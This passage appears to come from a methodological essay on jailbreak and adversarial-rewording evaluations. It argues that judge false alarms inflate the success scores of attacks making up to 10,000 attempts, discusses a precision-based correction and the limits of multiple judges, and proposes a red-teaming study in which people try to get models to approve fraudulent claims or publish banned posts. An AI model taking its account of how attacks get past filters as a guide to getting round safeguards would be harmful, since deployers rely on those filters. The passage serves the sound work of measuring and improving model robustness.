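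People labelled only replies that a separate judge had already flagged as harmful. This excluded plain refusals, which are easy to classify, so the near-chance figures apply only to doubtful cases. But these cases determine an attack's score. The paper's counts imply that people considered only 22% of the flagged replies harmful, although the printed percentages appear to be swapped.

Attacks that make many attempts benefit most from a judge's false alarms. If a judge wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless replies as harmful, an attack that generates 10,000 replies to a question is almost certain to get at least one flagged, which evaluations usually count as a success. One of the attacks made up to 10,000 attempts per question, and in one comparison its success rate went from the highest to the lowest after correction for false alarms.

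The correction multiplies the reported success rate by the judge's precision, which is the share of flagged replies that people also consider harmful. A reported rate of 80% with a precision of 25% becomes 20%. The correction can only lower the rate, because the study didn't look for harmful replies that the first judge had missed. It can also lower the rate too much when an attack has several flagged replies to the same question. With a precision of 22%, the chance that at least one of ten flagged replies is harmful would be 92% if the replies were independent.

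Using several judges didn't solve the problem, because sometimes they all gave the same wrong answer. Keeping only the 41 requests on which judges did best raised their average accuracy to 70%, but choosing requests by accuracy guarantees some of that improvement.

Invalid synonyms inflate the scores of word-swap attacks in much the same way. Without human checks, a study comparing scores from the two kinds of attack could find or miss a correlation because of errors in both sets of scores.

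### A study that could answer the question

Researchers would need to measure both kinds of resistance on many models. About 30 models would give an 80% chance of detecting a moderate correlation of 0.5, but closely related models would count for less than independent ones. To score resistance to rewording, researchers would need to run a separate search for rewordings that fool each model, and people would need to confirm that the altered texts kept their meaning.

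The other score should come from people trying to achieve a realistic goal, such as getting a fraudulent claim approved or a banned post published. They would see only what a real user sees, have the same limited number of attempts on every model, and be free to choose their methods. Judges who didn't know which model produced a result would decide whether the attack worked. Records of past attacks on deployed filters could show whether the participants' methods resembled those of real attackers.

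Researchers should then check whether the rewording score predicts resistance to these attackers better than clean accuracy does. The score and resistance could be correlated simply because newer models are better at everything. To test for a causal link, researchers could train half of the copies of each model to resist valid rewording, give the other half the same amount of ordinary training, and have the same attackers target both groups. If the first group did no better, training against reworded text would have little value as a security measure, even if it made the models better at handling language.
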